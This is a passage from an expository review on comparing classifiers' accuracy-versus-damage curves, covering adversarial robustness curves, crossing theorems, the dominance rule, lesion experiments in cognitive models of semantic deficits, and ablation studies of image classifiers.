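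R(ε) cannot fall as ε grows, because an attacker who may change an input by up to 2 units can also change it by only 1. An input's distance to its nearest error is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, or zero if it is already wrong. R(ε) is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε, so it is the cumulative distribution function of that distance. For example, if five images have distances of 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5, R(ε) is 20% at ε = 0, 40% at 1, 80% at 2 and 100% at 5.

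This means the whole curve takes little computation to draw. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each input, then sorting the distances and sweeping a threshold along them. To summarize the curve in one number, it suggests the mean or median distance. Both correspond to scores for damage curves. The mean distance is the area under the accuracy curve. In the example, accuracy is 0.8 for one unit, 0.6 for the next and 0.2 for the next three, so the area is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0, which is also the mean of the five distances. The median distance is the severity at which accuracy falls to half, so it is the tolerated severity for a fixed threshold of 50%.

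Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts the inputs for which the classifier's answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. The curve starts at zero for every classifier, which removes the baseline from the comparison. However, a classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect result.

### Reversals at any chosen severities

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved that for any two finite lists of severities, S and T, with no severity in common, there are a distribution of inputs and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every severity in S and the other at every severity in T.

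The proof needs only inputs on a line, placed between neighbouring severities. Here is a version with S = {1, 3} and T = {2, 4}:

1. All inputs belong to the same class and lie between 0 and 10. Classifier L is wrong only to the left of 0, and classifier R only to the right of 10. An input at 1.5 is therefore 1.5 away from L's nearest error and 8.5 away from R's.
2. Put one input at 9.5. At severity 1, R has one error and L has none.
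3. Put two inputs at 1.5. At severity 2, L has two errors and R still has one.
4. Put two inputs at 7.5. At severity 3, R has three errors and L has two.
5. Put two inputs at 3.5. At severity 4, L has four errors and R has three.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of L, out of 7 inputs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors of R, out of 7 inputs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower error | L | R | L | R |

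Longer lists only require more inputs. An experimenter who tested only severities 1 and 3 would find L ahead both times and miss the reversal between them.

Neither error curve can fall as severity increases, which limits how the curves can cross. If L's error at severity 3 were lower than R's error at severity 1, L would have to lead everywhere in between. Checking this requires only two tested severities. Large margins also limit how often the lead can change. If the trailing classifier is at least 10 percentage points behind at every tested severity, each change of lead raises the higher of the two errors by at least 10 points. Errors cannot exceed 100%, so the lead can alternate over at most ten severities.

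The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that training tends to produce them. That takes experiments.

### Crossings that depend on the distance measure

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in several ways. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance over all the pixel values, while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Risse and colleagues give an example in which two curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

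This can happen even with the simplest classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. Göpfert and colleagues proved that changing the distance measure only stretches or compresses such a classifier's curve along the horizontal axis, by a factor that depends on the boundary's direction. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to a boundary parallel to an axis are equal, but the ℓ∞ distance to a diagonal boundary is about 0.71 times the ℓ2 distance.

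Suppose classifier V has a boundary parallel to an axis, and every input lies at distance 1 from it. Classifier D has a diagonal boundary, with half of the inputs at an ℓ2 distance of 0.8 from it and half at 1.2. At an ℓ2 severity of 0.9, V makes no errors and D misclassifies half the inputs. At 1.1, V misclassifies every input and D still misclassifies only half, so their accuracy curves cross. Under ℓ∞, D's distances are 0.57 and 0.85 and V's are still 1, so D is never more accurate than V.

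Whether two damage curves cross can also depend on how weight noise is measured. Measuring it relative to the spread of each network's weights stretches each curve by its own factor, so two curves may cross under absolute noise but not under relative noise, or the other way round.

### Crossings between trained classifiers

Risse and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images during training. The KW method, named after Kolter and Wong, trains it to lower a provable upper limit on its worst-case error. The severities are fractions of the full range of a pixel value:

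| Severity | Error, adversarial training | Error, KW | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.43 | Adversarial training |
| 4/255 | 0.68 | 0.57 | KW |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 0.73 | KW |

Adversarial training looks better if networks are tested only at 1/255, but KW looks better by 19 points if they are tested only at 8/255. Of 22 recent papers that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 tested at a single severity. They also found that curves changed slope near the severity used in training, so a test at that severity is a poor guide to accuracy at higher severities.

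The crossing in this table is likely but not proven. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so the true errors may be higher than the measured ones. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, explains that attacks give an upper bound on accuracy under attack, while mathematical certification gives a lower bound that is often far too low. One network is certain to be more accurate than another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. At 1/255 the gap is 5 points, so the reversal would disappear if a stronger attack found another 6 points of error in the adversarially trained network and none in the other.

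Weak attacks can't easily explain every crossing. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared PGD adversarial training with TRADES, another method that trains on attacked images. On undisturbed CIFAR-10 images, PGD adversarial training was more accurate, at 87.3% against 84.9%. Under one iterative attack at a severity of 8/255, or about 0.03, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at 0.05 but behind at 0.15. So the curves cross at least twice, and the first crossing doesn't depend on the attack's strength at severity zero, where there is no attack.

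The curves of trained classifiers may cross because the classifier with the better baseline relies on many weak clues that are each easy to overturn. Göpfert and colleagues plot curves for an example by Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier can rely on one strong clue or on many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only this clue has an error of 10%, which doesn't change until the attacker can shift the clue by 1. Suppose there are also 100 weak clues, each shifted by 0.25 towards the right class but with random variation of standard deviation 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a classifier that uses it has an error of just 0.6%. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.25 cancels this advantage and raises the error to 50%. The two classifiers' curves cross at a severity of about 0.12.

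Despite these findings, benchmarks still test classifiers at a single severity, a practice that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They tested 20 robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and tracked how the rankings changed with severity. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two, although the researchers saw only one pair of ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the benchmark's usual severity. How much a single-severity ranking misleads evidently depends on the distance measure and on whether one cares about severities above or below the tested one.

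### The dominance rule

Suppose severity s occurs with probability w(s). A network's expected accuracy is the sum of w(s)·A(s) over all severities, and the difference between two networks is

Difference = Σ w(s) × [A₁(s) − A₂(s)]

The weights are never negative, so if network 1's curve is nowhere below network 2's, no term in the sum is negative and network 1 does at least as well whatever the weights are. Network 1 then dominates network 2. If the curves cross, network 1 leads at some severity and network 2 leads at another. Putting all the weight on one of these severities makes the network that leads there the winner. Which network is more robust therefore depends on how likely the different severities are.

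A network that dominates another in accuracy also has the higher tolerated severity at any fixed accuracy threshold, and it dominates whether the horizontal axis shows sparsity or compression ratio. But dominance applies only to the quantity on the vertical axis, so a network that dominates in accuracy can still have lower retention.

The weights often don't need to be precise. In the table from Risse and colleagues, adversarial training leads KW by 5 points at 1/255 and trails it by 19 at 8/255. If these are the only two severities that occur, the methods tie when 5p = 19(1 − p), where p is the probability of the weaker attack, so p = 0.79. Adversarial training is the better choice for someone who expects weak attacks 95% of the time, and KW is better for someone who expects them half the time. The estimate needs to be more precise only when it is near 79%.

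Assuming only that heavier damage is never more likely than lighter damage can be enough to decide between two networks whose accuracy curves cross. Any weighting that never rises with severity is a mixture of uniform weightings that start at zero and stop at different points. So if one network has the higher average accuracy from zero up to every stopping point, it also has the higher weighted average accuracy under all such weightings. In the last section's invented example, network A meets this condition as long as damage never exceeds about 42%.

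Area scores also weight severities, even when their inventors present them as a way to avoid choosing one. Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers by an index they describe as independent of ε. They build an ideal curve by taking, for each input, the largest distance that any tested classifier achieves, then divide the area under each classifier's curve by the area under the ideal one. Because the divisor is the same for every classifier, the index ranks them by area, or mean distance, and weights every severity equally up to the point where the ideal curve reaches zero. This removes the choice of a single ε, but different weights would suit an attacker who makes only small changes. The *RobustBench* leaderboard for corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, averages accuracy over corruption types and severities, which is also a choice of weights.

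*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much harm an unexamined weighting can do. Randomised smoothing classifies an input by adding noise to many copies of it and taking a vote. The winning class's share of the vote gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. Researchers commonly average this radius over the test inputs, counting wrong answers as zero. *MACER* (2020), which introduced a training method for such classifiers, notes that this average equals the area under the curve of accuracy against radius.

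Sun and colleagues compare two hypothetical classifiers on a test with two equally common classes. The first gives the same answer for every input and every noisy copy, so its votes are unanimous but it is right only half the time. The second is right on every input, with 90% of the votes each time. With 200 noisy copies per input and noise of standard deviation 1, the first classifier has the higher average radius, 0.913 against 0.909. Its accuracy curve stays at 50% out to a radius of about 1.83, while the second's stays at 100% out to about 0.91 and then drops to zero. The areas under the curves are almost equal, but few people would be indifferent between the two classifiers. With 100 copies per input, the second classifier has the higher average radius.

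The same thing happens with real classifiers, in a less extreme form. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.5, the training method CAT-RS raised the average radius from 0.562 to 0.757 compared with plain training on noisy images. It also reduced accuracy at radius zero from 68.7% to 62.3%, and the curves cross between radii of 0.25 and 0.5. Sun and colleagues found ten papers at leading conferences that trained a customised network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based the claim on the average radius, although their classifiers were not better at every radius. Sun and colleagues propose replacing the average radius with a dominance test on the whole distribution of vote shares, in which one classifier counts as consistently better only if it leads at every vote share from 50% to 100%.

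Requiring one network to dominate another at every severity would leave many pairs unranked. Crossings at severities that never occur in use can be ignored. For other crossings, the ranking needs a stated distribution of expected severities, which could come from fault records for a type of chip or be an assumption that readers can replace with their own.

### From attacked inputs to damaged networks

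The dominance rule is arithmetic on two curves, so it holds for accuracy under severed connections or weight noise as well as under attacks. The crossing theorem is about perturbed inputs and doesn't directly apply to damaged weights, but a similar construction works for randomly severed connections. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 equal signals and the network answers correctly as long as the total stays above a threshold. If damage severs each connection with probability one half, the surviving share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Because the share varies so little, the answer for a given input changes from almost always right to almost always wrong at a particular severity. That severity is higher for inputs that send stronger signals. One can reproduce the alternating pattern in the table for L and R by choosing how strongly each input drives each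 of two such networks.

Other results fail because average accuracy under random damage need not fall steadily. Suppose noise adds a random amount, with standard deviation σ, to the margin by which the right answer leads. An input with a margin of −0.1 is always wrong without noise, but it is right 16% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 46% of the time at σ = 1. For an input with a margin of +0.1, the chance of being right falls by the same amount. A little noise therefore raises average accuracy if the test set contains more inputs that are barely wrong than barely right. For noisy inputs, Levene and Harris similarly warn that the error may fluctuate around its baseline value when the noise is small, although they expect their bound on the error to grow with the noise.

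Worst-case damage inside a network is closer to an adversarial attack. If severity is the maximum number of connections that may be cut, the minimum accuracy can never rise with severity, because every smaller cut is still allowed. If severity is the exact number cut, the minimum can rise, since cutting one more connection might undo some of the harm. Even under the first definition, the curve is not a distribution of distances, because an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image, while the same damage applies to all of a network's inputs. Suppose cutting connection a makes the network misclassify only one input, and cutting connection b makes it misclassify only another. A single cut can make either input fail, but no single cut makes both fail, so the minimum accuracy on these two inputs after one cut is still 50%.

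For random damage, testing two severities cannot establish which network is more accurate between them, however far apart the curves are at both. An experimenter who suspects a reversal has to test severities in between, with enough damage draws at each to tell a real crossing from sampling error.

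## Lesion experiments in models of human cognition

Psychologists damage networks to test whether one model can account for both normal performance and the mistakes people make after a brain injury. They train a network on a task such as reading words or naming objects, damage it, and compare its errors with those of patients. When they plot two curves of accuracy against damage, the curves usually come from the same network tested on two kinds of item, such as animals and tools, so both share the same weights and the same randomly sampled damage.

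An influential early example is a reading model by Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice, first described in a 1989 technical report. The network learned to map the spellings of words to their meanings. According to Guest and colleagues, Hinton and Shallice damaged it in three ways: severing connections, removing units and adding noise to activations. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury, confuse words that look alike and words with related meanings. It was hard to see why one injury should cause both kinds of error, but the damaged network made both.

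### Early evidence that the form of damage matters little

David Plaut and Tim Shallice compared three ways of damaging a neural network: cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to the weights. All three produced equivalent deficits. Plaut and Shallice explained this by attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that a network settles into from many similar starting points. Any form of damage distorts the attractors, so a network given one word may settle into the pattern for a related word.

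John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached a similar conclusion with networks that signals pass through only once, and which therefore have no attractors. Their networks learned rules with exceptions. Besides severing, ablation, weight noise and weight scaling, they tried subtracting a constant from every weight. They attributed the differences between the five forms of damage to chance in applying it, and judged that in larger networks scaling was the least noisy approximation to the others.

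Many modellers then used a single form of damage without justifying the choice. This is reasonable if the forms are interchangeable. Otherwise, the choice becomes part of the theory of the disease, and the modeller needs a reason to think that the disease affects the brain in the way that damage affects the network.

### The claim that severing and noise differ

Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, made such a theory explicit. They compared two diseases that damage much the same region at the front of the temporal lobes. Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of all kinds of things. Survivors of herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, often have more trouble with living things than with manufactured ones. On a test with 30 animals and 30 artefacts, seven encephalitis patients named 61%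 of the animals and 83% of the artefacts on average. The four dementia patients who took the test averaged 45% for animals and 40% for artefacts.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues' model links pictures, verbal descriptions and names through a central layer of units, the hub. Severing the hub's connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts equally, as in dementia, while adding noise to the same connections impaired the naming of animals more, as in encephalitis. They reasoned that severing "dims" the signals, while noise distorts them without weakening them. Distortion makes similar items easy to confuse, and animals resemble one another more than artefacts do.

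They chose noise because they expected it to give this result, so the match alone is weak evidence. They therefore derived new predictions and tested them on the patients. One prediction was that dementia patients would more often give no specific name, while encephalitis patients would more often give the name of a similar item. The patients' errors fitted this prediction.

### Testing the claim with two sets of training items

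Guest and colleagues tested whether the result would hold with other training items. They used two sets of 48 items, each described by 216 features that are either present or absent. The "software set" came with a public version of the model. They generated the "template set" from the feature probabilities in the model's original description. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used a different set of 60 items, so this was a test of the explanation and not an exact replication.

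They damaged 20 networks per set by severing, weight noise, unit ablation and weight scaling, at 21 levels with 10 draws each, which makes 33,600 naming tests. For each network they calculated the area between the artefact curve and the animal curve, then a 95% confidence interval over the 20 networks. Positive values mean that artefact naming survived better:

| Form of damage | Software set | Template set |
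|---|---|---|
| Severing | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Weight noise | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Unit ablation | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Weight scaling | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The software set reproduced the published result, in that noise clearly hurt animals more and the interval for severing includes zero. With the template set, noise still hurt animals more, though by a smaller margin. Severing hurt artefacts more, which isn't the pattern of semantic dementia. Ablation and scaling also hurt animals more with one set and artefacts more with the other. The intervals can be compared across a row but not down a column, because each form of damage has its own horizontal axis.

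To check that the template set was typical, Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the same template and trained one network on each of the 20. The average area was −0.012 for severing, with a standard deviation of 0.006 between sets, and +0.039 for noise, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but the averages lie outside the intervals in the table, because those intervals cover variation between networks' starting weights and not variation between sets of items. For ablation, the average was −0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the variation between sets makes that result doubtful.

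### Why the training items mattered

Guest and colleagues tested whether severing favoured animals only with the template set because that set made animals easier to name. Neither of their two measures of difficulty explains the result. Before damage, the networks' output for names was slightly more accurate for animals than for artefacts with both sets, and the difference was larger with the software set, where severing gave animals no advantage. The patterns of activity in the hub were also more tightly packed for animals than for artefacts, by about the same margin in both sets.

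They then looked at the number of features. An animal has about 42 in the software set and 36 in the template set, while an artefact has about 25 in either. Guest and colleagues built further training sets to separate the effect of having many features from the effect of resembling other items:

- They scrambled the features so that no item systematically resembled another, but animals kept their larger number. Severing then hurt artefacts more, and noise affected both categories about equally.
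- They gave every category its usual number of features but let only the artefacts resemble one another. Artefacts then suffered more under both severing and noise.

Extra features protect items from severing, and resemblance makes them vulnerable to both forms of damage. In the software set, the two effects roughly cancel under severing, so the equal impairment is a coincidence of the items' statistics. In the template set, animals resemble one another less, so the benefit of their extra features outweighs the harm from resemblance. The main article attributes the difference to the number of animal features, but that can't be the whole cause. The modified template that reproduced the software set's results also had stronger resemblances among animals, and an earlier attempt that gave animals even more features had failed.

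These results also count against "dimming" as an account of severing. Nearly half of the trained weights were negative, so severing removes inhibition about as often as excitation. Weight scaling is a better way to dim signals, and it affected the two categories unequally with both sets. (Guest and colleagues write in their discussion that scaling hurt performance on artefacts more with both sets, but their interval for the software set shows the opposite.) Attractors were unnecessary too. Guest and colleagues trained 600 networks without attractors on the same two sets, and noise still hurt performance on living things more, while severing hurt performance on artefacts more. Some of the researchers behind the original claim have since proposed a different account of the two diseases, involving damage to different pathways and later relearning.

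### A model in which most forms of damage agree

Guest and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model of everyday routines by Matthew Botvinick and Plaut. The network simulates making coffee in 37 steps or tea in 20. Its context units hold its internal activity from the previous step, which lets it track its place in the task. Guest's team trained 12 networks and ran each one 500 times per task under each of five forms of damage, the fifth of which was activation noise.

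Light damage consisted of severing 5% of connections, ablating 5% of context units, or adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the weights or 0.10 to the activations. In all four cases, errors clustered where one subtask ends and another begins, for example after adding sugar. Heavier damage caused more errors within subtasks. Under all four forms of damage, the networks also tended to omit steps when making coffee and to insert coffee-making steps when making tea, probably because the model has learned only two routines, so when it departs from one it switches to the other.

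Weight scaling was the exception. It caused no errors in coffee-making until the factor fell below 0.88, or in tea-making until it fell below 0.49, and after that it caused only omissions. This counts against using scaling as a convenient substitute for random damage, as Bullinaria and Chater's result would suggest doing.

The other four agree in the kinds of error they produce and where those errors occur, but 5% severing doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy as much as 5% ablation. An accuracy curve also doesn't show whether a network fails on the same items each time. A network with weight noise tends to, because altered weights stay altered, while activation noise changes from one trial to the next. Some patients give the same answer to the same picture on successive occasions, and Guest and colleagues consider weight noise the better model for them.

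The forms of damage are therefore interchangeable for some models and some measures, but nobody has a rule for predicting which. The training items seem to matter most. Modellers who have only severed connections can't assume that their results hold for other forms of damage until they have tried several. We also don't know which form best imitates a disease. In one later language model, severed connections represent damage to the brain's white matter and weight noise represents damage to its grey matter, but Guest and colleagues find no support for this correspondence. Small, in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, objects more broadly that the usual ways of damaging networks are biologically implausible.

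### Matching severity by a second task

Severing and weight noise have no common severity axis. Lambon Ralph and colleagues solved this by using a second task, word–picture matching, to measure severity. A patient hears a name and points to one of ten drawings. They used the scores as follows:

1. Measure each patient's accuracy on word–picture matching.
2. Test the network on a similar task at each level of severing and each level of noise, averaging 25 damage draws per level.
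3. For each dementia patient, choose the level of severing at which the network's score is closest to the patient's. For each encephalitis patient, do the same with noise.
4. Compare naming at those levels, with no further adjustment.

Comparing networks with matched second-task scores rules out the possibility that noisy networks name animals badly only because they suffered more damage overall. The patient groups scored similarly on the matching task, averaging 90% for encephalitis and 86% for dementia, yet the dementia patients named far fewer pictures. The matched networks reproduced that difference.

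The same method would work for any two networks or forms of damage. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on the second task instead of the fraction of connections severed or the amount of noise. This also accounts for simple differences in weight size, since a network with larger weights just needs more noise to reach the same score.

Fitting a damaged network to patients' scores works poorly when those scores are near the maximum. Three of the 14 patients scored perfectly on the matching task, and an undamaged network would fit them as well as a slightly damaged one. Guest and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to fit a model to such patients.

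The choice of second task also matters. In the model's version, the network always picks one of eight pictures, choosing the one whose hub activity is most similar to the word's. But in naming, a weak signal produces no answer. Damage that weakens every signal could therefore lower naming scores while leaving matching scores almost intact. This scoring difference may explain part of the difference in naming between the two forms of damage, and a different second task could change the result.

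Comparing animals with artefacts under one form of damage needs no matching because both curves share an axis, so Guest and colleagues could plot naming directly against damage. They argue that matching wouldn't change which category is more impaired. This is true unless the two curves cross, in which case the answer depends on how severely the chosen patients are affected.

### Crossing curves and opposite deficits

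Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when an injury impairs one ability more than another, and a double dissociation when two patients show opposite patterns. In *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, Hillis and Caramazza (1991) described two patients with damage mainly to the left temporal lobe. Compared with other words, words for animals were more impaired in one patient and better preserved in the other. Hillis and Caramazza took this as evidence that the brain organises word meanings by category. The intuition is that if a single mechanism handled all categories, it would be hard to explain how damage could affect mainly animal words in one patient and spare them in another.

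Network models offered other explanations for category-specific deficits. The model in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) divided knowledge into visual and functional features rather than categories, and damaging it still produced these deficits. In such models, which category suffers can depend on where the damage falls. *Double dissociation of semantic categories in Alzheimer's disease* (Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues, 1997) and *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* (Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues, 1998) explained opposite deficits by how far widespread damage had progressed.

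The explanation relies on correlated features. Animals have many features that go together, such as fur, four legs and a tail, and these support one another when some are lost. Artefacts depend more on single distinguishing features, which have no such support. Light damage hurts artefacts more because it removes isolated features while groups of correlated features survive. As damage grows, the groups themselves fail, and the network loses whole categories of living things.

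A toy calculation, much simpler than their network, shows how this produces a crossing. In it, damage removes each feature with the same probability. Naming a tool requires its one crucial feature, while naming an animal requires any two of its three features, which support one another.

| Probability of losing a feature | Tool named | Animal named |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
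| 70% | 30% | 22% |

A mildly affected patient would be worse at tools than at animals, and the reverse would be true of a severely affected patient, although both have the same disease and neither has a separate store for tools or animals.

Some real patients fit this pattern. Gonnerman and colleagues found that mildly to moderately affected Alzheimer's patients may show no category deficit as a group, even though some individuals have more trouble with natural kinds and others with artefacts. Laws and Sartori (2005) warn that opposite deficits can cancel out in group averages. Opposite differences can also cancel out in the signed area between two crossing curves.

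Perry (1999), in *Testing a computational account of category-specific deficits*, examined the model of Devlin and colleagues and found that it failed four tests. It did not generalise properly to new items or cope with training sets of realistic size, small changes in architecture affected it too much, and its learning algorithm gave results that conflict with what is known about semantic organisation. Perry concluded that the reported results may be peculiar to that model. This criticism does not refute the idea that correlated features can cause a crossing, but there is little evidence that they do so in a realistic network.

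Guest and colleagues found another fragile crossing when they rebuilt a small model by Lorraine Tyler and colleagues, which has 20 hidden units and 16 items. Light and moderate severing of connections hurt the distinguishing features of artefacts more than those of animals, and severe severing did the reverse. The range of the random starting weights affected whether and where this crossing occurred. It appeared with weights between −0.01 and +0.01, moved to more severe damage with a somewhat wider range, and disappeared with a range of ±0.10. Adding noise to the weights produced no crossing.

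When identifying whole items, the same model did better on artefacts after light to moderate severing of its connections and better on living things after heavy severing. We can probably learn little about the model's knowledge from this reversal. Severing leaves the biases intact, so a network with no working connections gives the same answer for every item. In this model that answer was a living thing, which is correct for one of the eight living things and none of the eight artefacts. Any earlier lead for artefacts must therefore become a deficit by the time all the connections are severed.

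### Objections to inferring separate mechanisms

Unequal difficulty can produce a single dissociation without separate mechanisms, because harder items tend to fail first. It can also make two accuracy curves cross, if accuracy on one test starts high and falls quickly while accuracy on the other starts low and falls slowly. Researchers usually address this by matching the items beforehand. Lambon Ralph and colleagues matched theirs for familiarity and word frequency, among other things, and healthy people scored at ceiling on both categories. But perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty that only appears after damage.

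A stricter method compares the two patients on each task separately. In the toy example, the mild patient named 80% of the tools and 90% of the animals, while the severe patient named 30% and 22%. The mild patient is worse at tools than animals and the severe patient is worse at animals than tools, but the mild patient is better than the severe patient at both. If both scores depend only on a single quantity, such as the amount of network left intact, and rise with it, the patient with more of it must be better at both tasks. If one patient is better at animals and the other is better at tools, no such quantity can explain the scores, even if one test is much harder than the other.

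But even that pattern doesn't require two mechanisms. In the template set, severing connections spared animals and adding noise spared artefacts. If each form of damage reduced overall naming to 60%, the severed network might name 62% of animals and 58% of artefacts, and the noisy network the reverse. The severed network would then be better than the noisy one at animals and worse at artefacts, although both forms of damage acted on the same connections. This difference comes from the kind of damage, which is a second variable, not a second mechanism.

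A gap between two tasks that widens without the curves crossing is weaker evidence, because whether it widens can depend on the scale. Suppose accuracy on animals and tools falls from 95% and 90% to 60% and 45%. The gap triples from 5 points to 15, but the odds of a correct answer on animals fall slightly relative to tools, from 2.1 times as high to 1.8 times. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring knowledge. A crossing in accuracy is safer, because applying the same increasing transformation to both curves doesn't move it. Dividing each curve by its own baseline can still move the crossing, but it doesn't change the result of the stricter comparison between patients.

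Random damage to small networks can produce opposite deficits by chance. Suppose two tasks each depend on their own 10 units, and damage removes each unit with a probability of 20%. On average, 80% of the units survive for both tasks, but the difference between the two tasks' surviving shares in a single damage draw has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. With 1,000 units per task, the standard deviation is under 2 points. Averaging over many draws removes this effect from a damage curve, but each patient corresponds to a single draw. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* reports dissociations in small networks trained on two tasks and discusses how they would scale up to realistic networks. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that, once such small-scale effects are avoided, networks without separate modules show only single dissociations.

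The results with the template set partly answer the objection. The opposite effects of severing and noise persisted across 20 networks with 10 draws per level, which lucky damage to a few units can't explain. But these networks were small, with 64 hub units and 48 items, so it is unknown whether the effect would persist in a much larger network.

Chater argues that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence. *Commentary on Thomas* likewise rejects the uncritical step from a double dissociation to separate modules. A well-chosen extra test can supply some of the other evidence needed. Lambon Ralph and colleagues, whose encephalitis patients named animals less accurately than artefacts, asked them for more specific names, such as "kingfisher" instead of "bird"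 or "Rolls Royce" instead of "car". Makes of car resemble one another about as closely as kinds of bird do, so the gap should disappear if resemblance causes it, but remain if a store of animal knowledge is damaged. The patients named 28% of the animals and 34% of the artefacts. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 22-point gap on ordinary names. The result favours resemblance over a separate store, but with seven patients and 14 items per category, the test could easily have missed a modest remaining deficit.

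## Damage experiments on trained image classifiers

The lesion studies mostly compared two kinds of item inside one network. Researchers who damage image classifiers more often compare whole networks, to see whether the one with the higher damage curve has learned its task in a better way. Under random damage, it often has. But the ranking can reverse when the most important units are damaged first, and the training settings that flatten a damage curve often improve the network in other ways too.

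### Networks that memorise

A large network can learn a set of photographs with randomly shuffled labels, but only by memorising each picture, and what it learns is useless for new ones. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks that memorised to different degrees by shuffling different fractions of the labels in MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They expected a memorising network to use more of its capacity than one that had learned a general rule, so that random damage would be more likely to hit a part it relied on.

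Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Put the units in random order. In a convolutional network, a "unit" here means a feature map, the grid of outputs that one learned pattern detector produces as it scans the image.
2. Fix the output of the first few units at zero and measure accuracy.
3. Add more units to the ablated set until none are left.
4. Repeat with other random orders, ten in all, and average.

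The experiments ablated units in every hidden layer of the MNIST network but only in the last three layers of the other two, so the horizontal axes cover different shares of each network. On all three datasets, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on correct labels, although a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always lead to an earlier loss.

The vertical axis shows accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on random labels does no better than chance on test images. Strictly speaking, these are therefore not damage curves. Every network started close to 100%, so the curves can be compared without correcting for unequal baselines. But they show how well a damaged network retains what it learned, including random labels, rather than how well it classifies new images.

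Morcos and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to every unit's output, in proportion to that output's normal variation. Scaling the noise this way largely avoids the ReLU rescaling problem. Networks trained on shuffled labels again did worse, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so the team trained 200 networks of one design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. Only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of each training step) differed. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks, covering 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Morcos and colleagues then repeatedly drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one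 with the largest area:

| The pick was among the | Using the area | By pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 48 | 13% of the time | 2% |
| Best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| Best 10 | 98% | 21% |

The selected classifier's test accuracy was on average about one point below the best available. The area therefore works well for drawing up a shortlist without test data, but it is poor at identifying the most accurate classifier.

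These results don't show that relying less on single units makes a network generalise, because the learning rate may affect both. Dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step, gives a more direct test because it trains the network under similar damage. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. Ablating up to the fraction of units dropped in training did little harm, whether the labels were correct or shuffled. Beyond that fraction, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster, a difference that an experimenter who stopped at 10% ablation would have missed. So a network can tolerate a fair amount of damage without having learned anything general.

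Unequal baselines are also a problem when the area is used as a measure of generalisation. In *AL2*, El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) used the area to evaluate a training penalty on strong activations, in networks trained on MNIST with 75% of the labels wrong. The area was 15.2 out of 100 for the plain network and 47.7 for the penalised one. But their test accuracies before damage were 25.8% and 68.5%, so the plain network had much less accuracy to lose. Dividing each area by test accuracy, as a stand-in for the start of the curve, reduces the threefold difference to 0.59 for the plain network against 0.70 for the penalised one. If the chance level of 10% is first subtracted from both area and accuracy, the ratios are 0.33 and 0.64. The penalty does seem to help, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the correction.

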